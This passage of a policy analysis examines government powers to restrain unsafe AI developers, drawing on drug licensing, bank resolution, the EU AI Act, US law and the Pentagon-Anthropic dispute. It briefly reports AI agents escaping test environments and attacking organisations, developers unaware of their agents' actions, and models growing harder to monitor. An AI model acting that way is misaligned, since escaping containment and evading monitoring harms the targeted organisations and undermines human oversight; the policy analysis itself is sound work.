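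Brazil made such threats repeatedly, so its record is better evidence of credibility than a single crisis. It had promised free HIV treatment to everyone who needed it, so the price of patented drugs directly affected its health budget. In 2001 it threatened to license Merck's efavirenz and Roche's nelfinavir. Merck cut its price by more than half. Roche held out until the health minister announced that he would issue a licence, then cut its price by a further 40%. Brazil had a state laboratory that could make HIV drugs, so neither company could assume that the government was bluffing.

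By 2007 the bargaining over efavirenz had broken down. Brazil was paying about $1.59 a tablet and wanted to pay the roughly 65 cents that Merck charged Thailand. Merck offered a 30% cut. In May President Lula signed a compulsory licence, and Brazil began importing generic tablets from India at around 45 cents, paying Merck a royalty of 1.5%. Merck called this an "expropriation of intellectual property" that would hurt patients who needed new treatments. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) quotes this reaction as typical of the case against such licences.

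The 2007 licence was a failure of deterrence, because the threat had not brought Merck to Brazil's price and the government had to act. But it also showed every other company that sold HIV drugs to Brazil that the government would carry out a threat. No march-in case has given companies similar proof.

These episodes are anecdotes with no control group, and price negotiations that involved a patent threat are more likely to make the news when the price falls. Still, they suggest that a company will concede when the government can specify what it wants and has another supplier ready.

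### Europe's crisis licence

The European Union recently created a power of this kind, paying close attention to the owner's interests. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025) lets the European Commission license a patented invention across the Union during a declared crisis. According to Chambers' *New EU regulation on compulsory licenses in crisis or emergency situations*, the regulation took effect on 19 January 2026.

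*Compulsory licensing of patents in crisis situations* (European Parliament, 2025) lists four conditions that must all hold before a compulsory licence is granted. The EU must have declared a crisis or emergency under one of the laws named in an annex. The invention must be needed to supply products relevant to the crisis. Other means, including a voluntary agreement, must be unable to secure those products within a reasonable time. The patent owner must have had the chance to comment. The licence is non-exclusive, ends no later than the crisis does, and goes only to a firm able to make or market the product and pay the owner.

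Negotiators changed the scheme in patent owners' favour. *Compulsory licensing of patents for crisis management* (Mildebrath and Carmona Bas, 2024) reports that the negotiators excluded semiconductor and gas-supply crises, dropped a proposed cap on licence fees, and removed patent owners from the list of those the Commission can fine. The regulation also creates no duty to disclose trade secrets.

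The regulation's drafters sensibly wanted the procedure itself to encourage voluntary deals, which owners can still make after it has begun. The safeguards reassure cooperative owners, because intervention is allowed only in a declared crisis, after other means have proved inadequate. But they also weaken the threat against uncooperative owners, who can withhold unpublished know-how without being fined, even if a manufacturer needs it to make the product. It is too early to say how owners will respond.

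### What a threat did to drug prices

In 1993 the Clinton administration was preparing a health care reform that Congress never passed, and word leaked that spring that it would control drug prices. The most careful measurement of a threat's effect in this field, *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006), examines whether drug companies held back price rises to make regulation less likely.

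The study used monthly list prices for 106 of the best-selling prescription drugs from 1989 to 1996, and a separate set of prices that buyers actually paid for antibiotics. In 1990, Merck was the only company to promise publicly to keep its price rises at or below inflation. By March 1993 nine companies had made that promise, and twelve more joined during the year. The industry's trade association asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce the promise jointly, with independent audits. The department refused on 1 October 1993.

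The list prices show that companies coordinated anyway. In the six months to October 1993, 82 of the 162 price changes in the sample fell between 4.15% and 4.25%. Before then, no more than one or two changes in any period had been 4.2%, and any clustering tended to be at round numbers such as 5%.

To test whether politics caused the cluster, Ellison and Wolfram compared companies that had more or less to fear from regulation. They measured the share of each company's revenue that came from drugs used mainly by the elderly, since the government could most easily control prices through Medicare, its insurance programme for older people. They also measured the remaining life of each company's patents, because a company with many years of sales ahead has more reason to give up some profit now. Companies with more drugs for the elderly were more likely to choose 4.2%, although this result was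 significant only at the 10% level. Patent life made no clear difference. In 1992, before the threat peaked, companies with more drugs for the elderly had if anything been less likely to keep to moderate increases, which supports a political explanation.

The companies' concessions were less impressive. General inflation had been at or below 4.0% since mid-1991, so their 4.2% price rise broke their public promise. The antibiotic data also show a much weaker effect on the prices buyers paid than on published prices. Changes in the prices buyers paid varied least in the same six months, but only slightly less than in the six months before, and they did not cluster at a single figure. Ellison and Wolfram could not tell whether the companies had tried and failed to restrain the prices buyers paid, or had cared mostly about the published ones.

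They were more confident that the restraint lasted. The most exposed companies did not raise prices faster after the reform failed, at least during the period the data covered. The threat may also have held back research spending, whose growth slowed more than sales growth during the reform debate, perhaps because companies expected price controls on future drugs.

Ellison and Wolfram also describe studies of other industries with similar results. Victor Stango found that large credit card issuers were more likely to cut interest rates after politicians threatened to cap them. Erfle and McMillan studied large American oil companies during the price shocks of the late 1970s. They found that when television covered the issue heavily, the companies held down the price of heating oil, which voters bought, relative to the price of the oil they sold to power stations. In both cases, the companies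 that politicians were most likely to notice made the largest concessions.

This evidence concerns threatened legislation, which would have bound a whole industry for years, whereas a standing right to act against one company is a narrower threat. But the result confirms Glazer and McMillan's prediction that companies will restrain themselves to forestall regulation, and it gives reason for caution about which kind of restraint to expect.

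### What licences did once governments imposed them

Moser and Voena studied a compulsory licensing programme that grew out of the First World War, when the US confiscated the patents of German and other enemy owners under the Trading with the Enemy Act. From 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of the chemical patents to American firms. The programme was not designed to deter the owners from any conduct.

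The study compares 7,248 patent subclasses, each a narrow field of chemistry, over time. Of these, 336 contained at least one licensed patent. New tariffs and better scientific training affected all the subclasses, but licensing affected only those 336. After the war, American inventors took out an average of 0.151 more patents per subclass each year in the licensed fields than in the others, an increase of nearly 25% over the average of 0.619. The study's more cautious summary figure is 20%. A check that treated French inventors as eligible for the licences, though they were not, found no effect, as expected if licensing caused the increase.

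The full benefit took eight or nine years. American firms had the confiscated German patents but often lacked the skill to use them. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from the patents and could not. The German company BASF had left critical details of its ammonia process out of its patent application, and American firms needed almost a decade to reproduce the process.

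More surprisingly, Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that compulsory licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany, the patent owners' home country. This weakens the common objection that licences remove the incentive to invent, and suggests that using these powers may harm society less than officials fear. But German companies did not file their patents expecting war and confiscation, and a standing power, which investors can see in advance, might affect their decisions differently. German chemical companies also could not have kept their American patents by behaving better, so neither study can show whether the prospect of a licence changes an owner's conduct.

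### Taking over a failing bank

Bank regulators hold the power that most resembles a step-in right over a model. When a bank is about to fail, they can remove its managers, take control, and sell it or wind it down while customers keep access to their accounts. This power, called resolution, should make banks more careful in advance, because shareholders and some lenders expect to lose their money and managers expect to lose their jobs.

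A threat to intervene is believable only if regulators can carry it out without wrecking the economy, which they could not do with the largest banks in 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore made large American banks write plans for their own orderly failure, known as living wills. If a plan is not credible and the bank does not fix it, regulators can demand more capital or restrict the bank's growth, and after two more years they can order it to sell businesses. They have used the milder powers, as in December 2016, when they barred Wells Fargo from setting up new foreign banking units or buying non-bank companies because its plan still had faults. The bank revised the plan, and the regulators lifted the restrictions four months later. This is one of the better examples of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid working on a very large company.

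Regulators also often use the power to close a bank outright, at least on small banks. They closed 465 American banks between 2008 and 2012, so small banks had good reason to take the threat seriously.

The bank failures of 2023 tested regulators' power to close failing banks on larger institutions. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209bn in assets, had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42bn on 9 March and asked for about $100bn more the next day, when regulators closed the bank. Shareholders lost their investment and the senior managers lost their jobs, as deterrence theory requires. Yet the government also protected every depositor because it feared that the panic would spread. This included depositors with far more than the $250,000 insurance limit, who were among the people supposed to watch the bank and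 leave if it took too much risk.

The supervisors had seen many of the bank's problems, and the main failure was that they did not force the bank to fix them in time. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In the terms of the developer's comparison, p was fairly high but q was low, and the managers carried on.

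Credit Suisse collapsed the same month. Swiss authorities had spent years preparing a resolution plan for it, but instead arranged a sale to its rival UBS, with a government guarantee against some of the losses. Shareholders received about 3bn francs, while holders of 16bn francs of the bank's riskiest bonds received nothing. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued that resolution would probably have set off an international financial crisis. Whether or not she was right, any large bank can now take into account that a government may prepare a plan in calm conditions and then judge it too harmful to follow in a crisis.

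### Withholding a product and releasing one too soon

Government rights to intervene over patents are a weaker precedent for AI than they first appear, because they mostly target owners who keep something back. Even the "health or safety" ground for march-in covers people who need an invention and cannot get enough of it, as in NIST's examples of masks and clean water. The remedy there is to bring in more suppliers, but if Tarn, the hypothetical developer with weak safeguards, released a dangerous model, more suppliers would only spread the danger. Tarn also profits from the release that the government hopes to prevent, so a threat has to overcome its interest in releasing early, whereas a patent owner accused of neglecting an invention usually had some interest in selling it already.

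The drug negotiations worked under conditions that a government facing an unsafe model would often lack. Thompson and the Brazilian ministers wanted a lower price, and anyone could see whether they had got it. Whether a model is safe enough to release is much harder to observe. Ellison and Wolfram found that companies under threat conceded more on published prices than on the prices buyers paid, and a developer might similarly improve its public safety reports more than its safeguards. Access to the model itself would be the equivalent of the antibiotic data.

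Brazil needed another producer of the drug to make its threat credible. A government that only wants to suspend a hosted model has an advantage here because it needs no second supplier, although users who depend on the model may need one badly. If the government wanted another company to run the model, patent law would be little help. The European scheme expressly excludes trade secrets, and the American chemists of 1923 had trouble even with inventions that their owners had published.

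AI is also closer to banking than to drug licensing in how quickly officials might have to act. NIH could take months over a petition because Xtandi would still be on sale when it finished. Silicon Valley Bank's regulators had about two days, and officials might have no longer than that after a developer releases a dangerous model. The bank's supervisors already had access, legal powers and a long list of known faults, but they had not used the milder measures available earlier. By the time they acted, they could only close the bank, and the government was afraid to make uninsured depositors bear the losses its own rules assigned to them.

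## Which powers over AI models do governments hold?

In late 2026 most governments have no power designed to stop an unsafe AI model. The European Union is the main exception, because its AI Act lets officials test a model and require its withdrawal from the European market. China decides before release whether the public may use a model. American federal officials have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for patents, wars, foreign threats and government purchasing.

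| | Access | Licence | Restriction | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Documents and testing, up to the model weights | Patents only, in a declared crisis | Withdrawal from the EU market | None |
| United States (federal) | Mostly by contract or agreement | Patents and copyrights, with payment | Foreign dealings, government purchases, unlawful business practices | None written for AI |
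| California and New York | Reports and summaries | None | Fines for breaking reporting duties | None |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing | Patents, with payment | General emergency powers | General emergency powers |
| China | Testing before public release | Patents | Refusal or suspension of a public service | None written for AI |

### From a question to a recall in the European Union

The AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU. All providers must document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most powerful models, which the act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

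The European Commission usually starts by asking for information. *Article 91* lets it request the documents that a provider already has to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Tarn, the hypothetical developer whose safeguards fail when users split up a harmful request, would risk a fine if it received a broad enough information request and left its testers' findings out of the reply.

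Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents do not settle the matter or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office first consults a board of representatives from the member states. A warning from the act's panel of independent scientists can also prompt an evaluation. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

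*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, lets officials ask for a model's weights, which the article does not mention. They can also ask for the computers that host the model and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and they can make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the officials do. This matters in Tarn's case, because a developer that could watch the tests could block the exact prompts the testers tried without fixing the underlying weakness. The outside experts must keep what they see confidential and follow security procedures.

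Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with some of its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Every measure must be necessary and appropriate, but the Commission can demand measures against a risk only if an evaluation has also raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article sets no such condition for withdrawal. A provider can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office. The Commission can then make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action, which gives a cooperative developer some of the assurance that deterrence requires. Under the July rules, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments or the model's risks change significantly.

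Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the act, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply in writing, and hear its case. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or raise the fine.

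These steps could take months, during which Tarn's customers would still be using the model. The July regulation therefore adds a faster route. The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight suggests the provider has broken the act. This is the closest power in force to the Tuesday order that would suspend Tarn's model.

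A developer might challenge such an order in court. The regulation is based on two provisions of the AI Act that require the Commission to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. The developer could argue that neither provision lets the Commission give itself a new power to ban a model, even temporarily. The Commission could answer that an interim order only lets it do earlier what Article 93 already allows. According to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, so the courts have had little time to consider the question.

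Suppose Tarn has a worldwide turnover of $5bn, so the largest possible fine is $150m. Tarn gains $400m by releasing early, so the fine alone would not deter it even if it were certain. Tarn could keep serving the rest of the world during a European ban, but if a fifth of the $1.5bn loss from a worldwide suspension came from Europe, the ban would cost it $300m, or $450m with the fine. The expected loss would exceed the gain only if the Commission had more than about an 89% chance of finding the flaw and acting on it. The EU can therefore deter a developer with large European sales much more easily than one that could do without them.

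### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Providers have had to comply with these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. That must be too late, because Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported the requests on 26 August.

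One group of requests covered security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this first use of the new powers but did not name the companies. A second group went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office.

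Lawyers might disagree about how binding the letters were. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In some EU procedures, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Mondaq describes that rule for certain AI systems but treats requests to model providers as legally binding. The act supports Mondaq's reading, since Article 91 requires providers to supply the information and Article 101 allows a fine if they do not.

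The Commission's next requests followed accidents over the summer. In July, agents running on models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than 700 agents joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. By 12 October, the Commission was demanding answers from both companies about the risks of their models, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

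The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a serious problem for self-reporting, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

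Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wanted the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they asked for the whole sequence of powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

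In early December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also notes that proceedings could worsen relations with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. Both developers know that trade retaliation would be part of C, the cost of acting in the government's comparison.

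Four months is too short a time to call the power a failure, and Ayres and Braithwaite would also recommend starting with questions. But so far, other developers have seen the Commission write letters after a serious incident and have not seen it impose a restriction or a fine.

### When a model escapes before its release

The summer's incidents also exposed uncertainty about whether the act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question, and lawyers disagree on the answer, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

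The companies can rely on Article 2 of the act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission can rely on Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's position is stronger if the model was already on sale when it escaped, because the provider's duties would clearly have begun by then.

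Internal deployment raises a similar problem. The act's preamble suggests that the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Tarn could argue that using its unreleased model to write research code is exempt. The Commission might reply that the code goes into Tarn's next product. If Tarn is right, the Commission cannot act until the release, and by then the model may already have escaped and caused harm.

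### Britain and China

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, a government body with its own technical staff, tests leading developers' models before and after release, but only by agreement, and it cannot stop a release. Ministers do hold some general powers. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets them block the purchase of a company or its technology, but it applies only when there is a buyer. The Patents Act 1977 lets the government use a patented invention in return for payment. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which Parliament wrote with floods and terrorist attacks in mind, allows temporary regulations when a grave emergency is happening or about to happen. These regulations can even requisition or destroy property, but they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. If Tarn were British and declined to let the institute test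 its model, officials could do little about Monday's release beyond persuasion.

China in practice licenses the deployment of generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers such a service to the public. Although this is formally a registration, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and its provincial offices test the model and decide whether to accept the filing, so the company has to wait for permission to launch. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. A technical standard published that year tells companies to check that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and many of the risks it lists concern political content. Officials can also order a company to suspend a service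 that breaks the rules. The regulator uses its licensing power routinely, which makes the threat believable. However, the system mainly controls the content that models produce for the Chinese public, and the 2023 rules do not apply to a model that a company develops and uses only internally.

### American powers to use a company's technology

During the Cipro dispute, Senator Schumer wanted to use 28 U.S.C. 1498, which lets the federal government, or a contractor working for it, use any American patent without the owner's permission. The owner cannot get a court order to stop the use and can only sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation". Unlike march-in, this power covers inventions that received no public money, and the government can use it without a long proceeding first. A separate part of the section applies a similar rule to copyrights.

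The statute fits AI models badly because it does not cover trade secrets and, like a patent licence, would not oblige Tarn to hand over its secret weights. Copyright might help if the government already had a copy of the weights, but it is unclear whether copyright protects them, since American law requires a human author and training sets the numbers automatically. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply, may reach further.

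The government can also obtain rights by making them a condition of purchase. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, published a draft contract clause that would give the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose. A company could avoid the clause by not selling to the government.

Such a licence would not let officials delay Tarn's release or restrict its private customers. It could also remove a safeguard, because a developer that found an agency using the model dangerously but lawfully would have no right to withdraw permission. For a hosted model, the government's use would also depend on the developer continuing to provide the service. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that a government controls a model on its own terms only when it holds the weights, because no supplier can then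 cut off access. The draft clause grants a right to use the system but not to receive the weights.

### American powers to restrict a model

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block or prohibit a wide range of transactions. The emergency must concern an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and the transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A president could use the act to stop Tarn from serving customers in a hostile country. Using it to stop an American company from selling a flawed model to American power companies would be much harder, although government lawyers might argue that the company's foreign shareholders have an interest in its property.

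The act also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer that published its weights could argue that the weights are also informational materials, and no court has settled this question. LawAI notes that export rules, similarly, generally do not cover software that its owner has already published without restrictions, which would include most open-weight models.

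Supply-chain laws let the government refuse a company's products. 10 U.S.C. 3252 allows the defence secretary to exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive military and intelligence systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert those systems. 41 U.S.C. 1323 is part of a 2018 law that created a council to recommend excluding or removing risky technology across the federal government. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* identifies these as the two authorities used to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026. Neither statute lets officials stop a private company from buying a developer's model for its own business. A developer that depends on federal contracts, or on customers who have them, might still lose a great deal if excluded.

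For a domestic release, consumer protection law may be more useful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has already made companies delete models. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed in a settlement to delete facial recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition in its shops after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. If Tarn advertised its safeguards as reliable while its testers knew otherwise, the FTC would have a plausible case for deception. But both settlements came after the systems had been in use for years. A developer that warned customers about the flaw would also be harder to accuse.

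Existing law gives even less support for a government takeover of an AI model. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of radio stations in a war or national emergency, with compensation to their owners. Data centres have little in common with radio stations, and LawAI ranks this provision among the less promising authorities for overseeing AI. LawAI also concludes that existing federal powers, even combined, could not provide a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier models, which would need new legislation.

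### What the states can stop

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report before they release a new frontier model, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

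California cannot use SB 53 to block a release. The attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1m per violation, a small fraction of Tarn's $400m gain. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the attorney general seek a court order against them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

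New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

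These laws may still help deter unsafe deployment by raising p, the chance that somebody detects a danger. An employee who reports the split requests has legal protection, and a false statement in Tarn's published plan could support a lawsuit. State attorneys general can also use general consumer protection laws to ask courts to forbid unlawful business practices. According to ECO, Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several American states were already investigating the summer's incidents. The federal government may interfere, however, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

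### Paying for what the government takes

Any American power to intervene must also comply with the Constitution, whose Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The leading case on secret information is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. The chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and the law allowed the agency to use the data when considering competitors' applications and to publish some of it.

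The Court held that trade secrets are property, and that whether there was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using or publishing data from those years in breach of the guarantee could be a taking. From 1978 the statute set out how the agency would use companies' data. Monsanto submitted its later data knowing this, in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, and the Court found no taking of that data.

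If Congress made government access to a model a condition of its release, a developer that released the model would have accepted that condition. The condition would be easier to defend if officials used the model's weights only for safety testing and kept them secret.

Developers have good replies. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers objected to a rule that made them set aside part of their crop for the government. The Court rejected the comparison with *Monsanto* because selling raisins is an ordinary activity, not a special benefit that the government can trade for property. A developer could say the same about selling software. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' secret ingredient lists public. Unlike Monsanto's data, which only supported its product, a model's weights are the product, so handing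 them to a competitor could destroy most of their value.

Even if the developer wins, it may get only money. In *Monsanto*, the Court refused to block the programme because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. Compensation for the forced transfer of a leading model could still be extremely expensive for the government. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* reports that investors valued Anthropic at $380bn in February 2026, and much of that value presumably lay in its models. Officials who expected to pay compensation on this scale would be slow to act, and a developer could foresee that.

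A suspension costs the government much less, because courts have long let governments ban harmful uses of property without paying the owner. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) the Supreme Court upheld a prohibition law that made a brewery nearly worthless, and in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) it upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers that traders already owned. Tarn would keep its weights during a suspension and could sell the service again once the safeguards worked. The government also would not always need to hold a hearing first. In 1908 the Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy rotten poultry immediately, because the owner could sue later if the inspectors were wrong.

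The president also needs authority from Congress for a takeover. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because no statute had authorised the seizure. Officials who directed Tarn's model on the president's order alone would face the same objection.

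### Whether model weights are speech

A developer may also claim that restricting a model violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The paper is meant to help legislators restrict dangerous AI, so it makes a careful case for one side.

They rely largely on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an arms export licence. A trial judge held that his source code, the version that programmers read, was speech. Mark and Scher read the later appeal ruling as denying that status to object code, the version that computers run. Model weights are even less readable than object code, since nobody can learn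 what a model will output on a subject by looking at billions of numbers.

That interpretation relies too heavily on the Bernstein appeal. The judges protected Bernstein's source code but left the status of object code open, and the court later withdrew their opinion for a rehearing that never took place. In a 2001 case about a program that unlocked DVDs, another appeals court held that computer code can be speech. Developers can also argue that they train a model to express certain values and avoid certain statements, much as an editor shapes a newspaper. Researchers who publish weights may have a stronger free-speech claim than companies that sell access, because other researchers study the weights to learn how the model works.

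The government might be able to restrict a model even if the model counts as speech. In the DVD case, the court upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it conveyed. An order to stop Tarn's model from attacking power station software would have a similar justification, but an order against a model whose political answers displeased the government would not.

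Requiring approval before release is harder to defend legally, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask permission to speak. Mark and Scher think such a system could survive if it had clear standards and proper procedures. The Supreme Court required such safeguards of film censors in 1965, saying they had to decide quickly and go to court themselves to ban a film. Mark and Scher are less optimistic about keeping AI research secret, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger to the public. They also expect judges to demand a clear law from Congress before an agency claims authority over a whole industry, and they worry that ordinary rule-making is too slow for AI.

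The TikTok case suggests that a well-drafted law could survive a court challenge. In 2024 Congress required the app's Chinese owner to sell its American business or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied but accepted the government's concern that China could collect data on tens of millions of Americans. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while he looked for a buyer, and the app stayed available.

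## What happened when the Pentagon threatened to compel access to Claude?

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, threatened to force Anthropic to supply its Claude models without two limits on their use. Anthropic refused, and the administration tried to cut the company off from federal business. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the attempted cutoff was lawful.

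### From a contract dispute to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200m. The company's usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. These limits were contractual promises, and according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic could not see how the department used the model, and could not alter it or shut it down once it was installed.

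In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the negotiations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

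Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

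Amodei refused publicly on Thursday. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. Hegseth followed with the supply-chain designation. He also barred every company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, which would have included Amazon and Google, Anthropic's suppliers of computing power. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned the Defense Production Act. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) concluded in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the administration had apparently dropped that threat.

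Anthropic received formal notices on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said the two sides were "very close". They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Congress last extended it to September 2026, so any later use depends on another extension. President Biden had used one part of it to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests, a requirement that has since been withdrawn. Hegseth was probably threatening to use a much stronger part. Rozenshtein (2026) examined that part in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the day after the meeting. The strength of the government's case depends on what it orders a company to do.

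The Pentagon has a strong legal case if it only wants to be served first. The president can require a company to fill defence orders before other customers' orders, and agencies regularly do this, including for software. If Anthropic had been short of computing power, the Pentagon could have required it to put military orders first. But the Pentagon already had Claude, and its complaint was about the terms.

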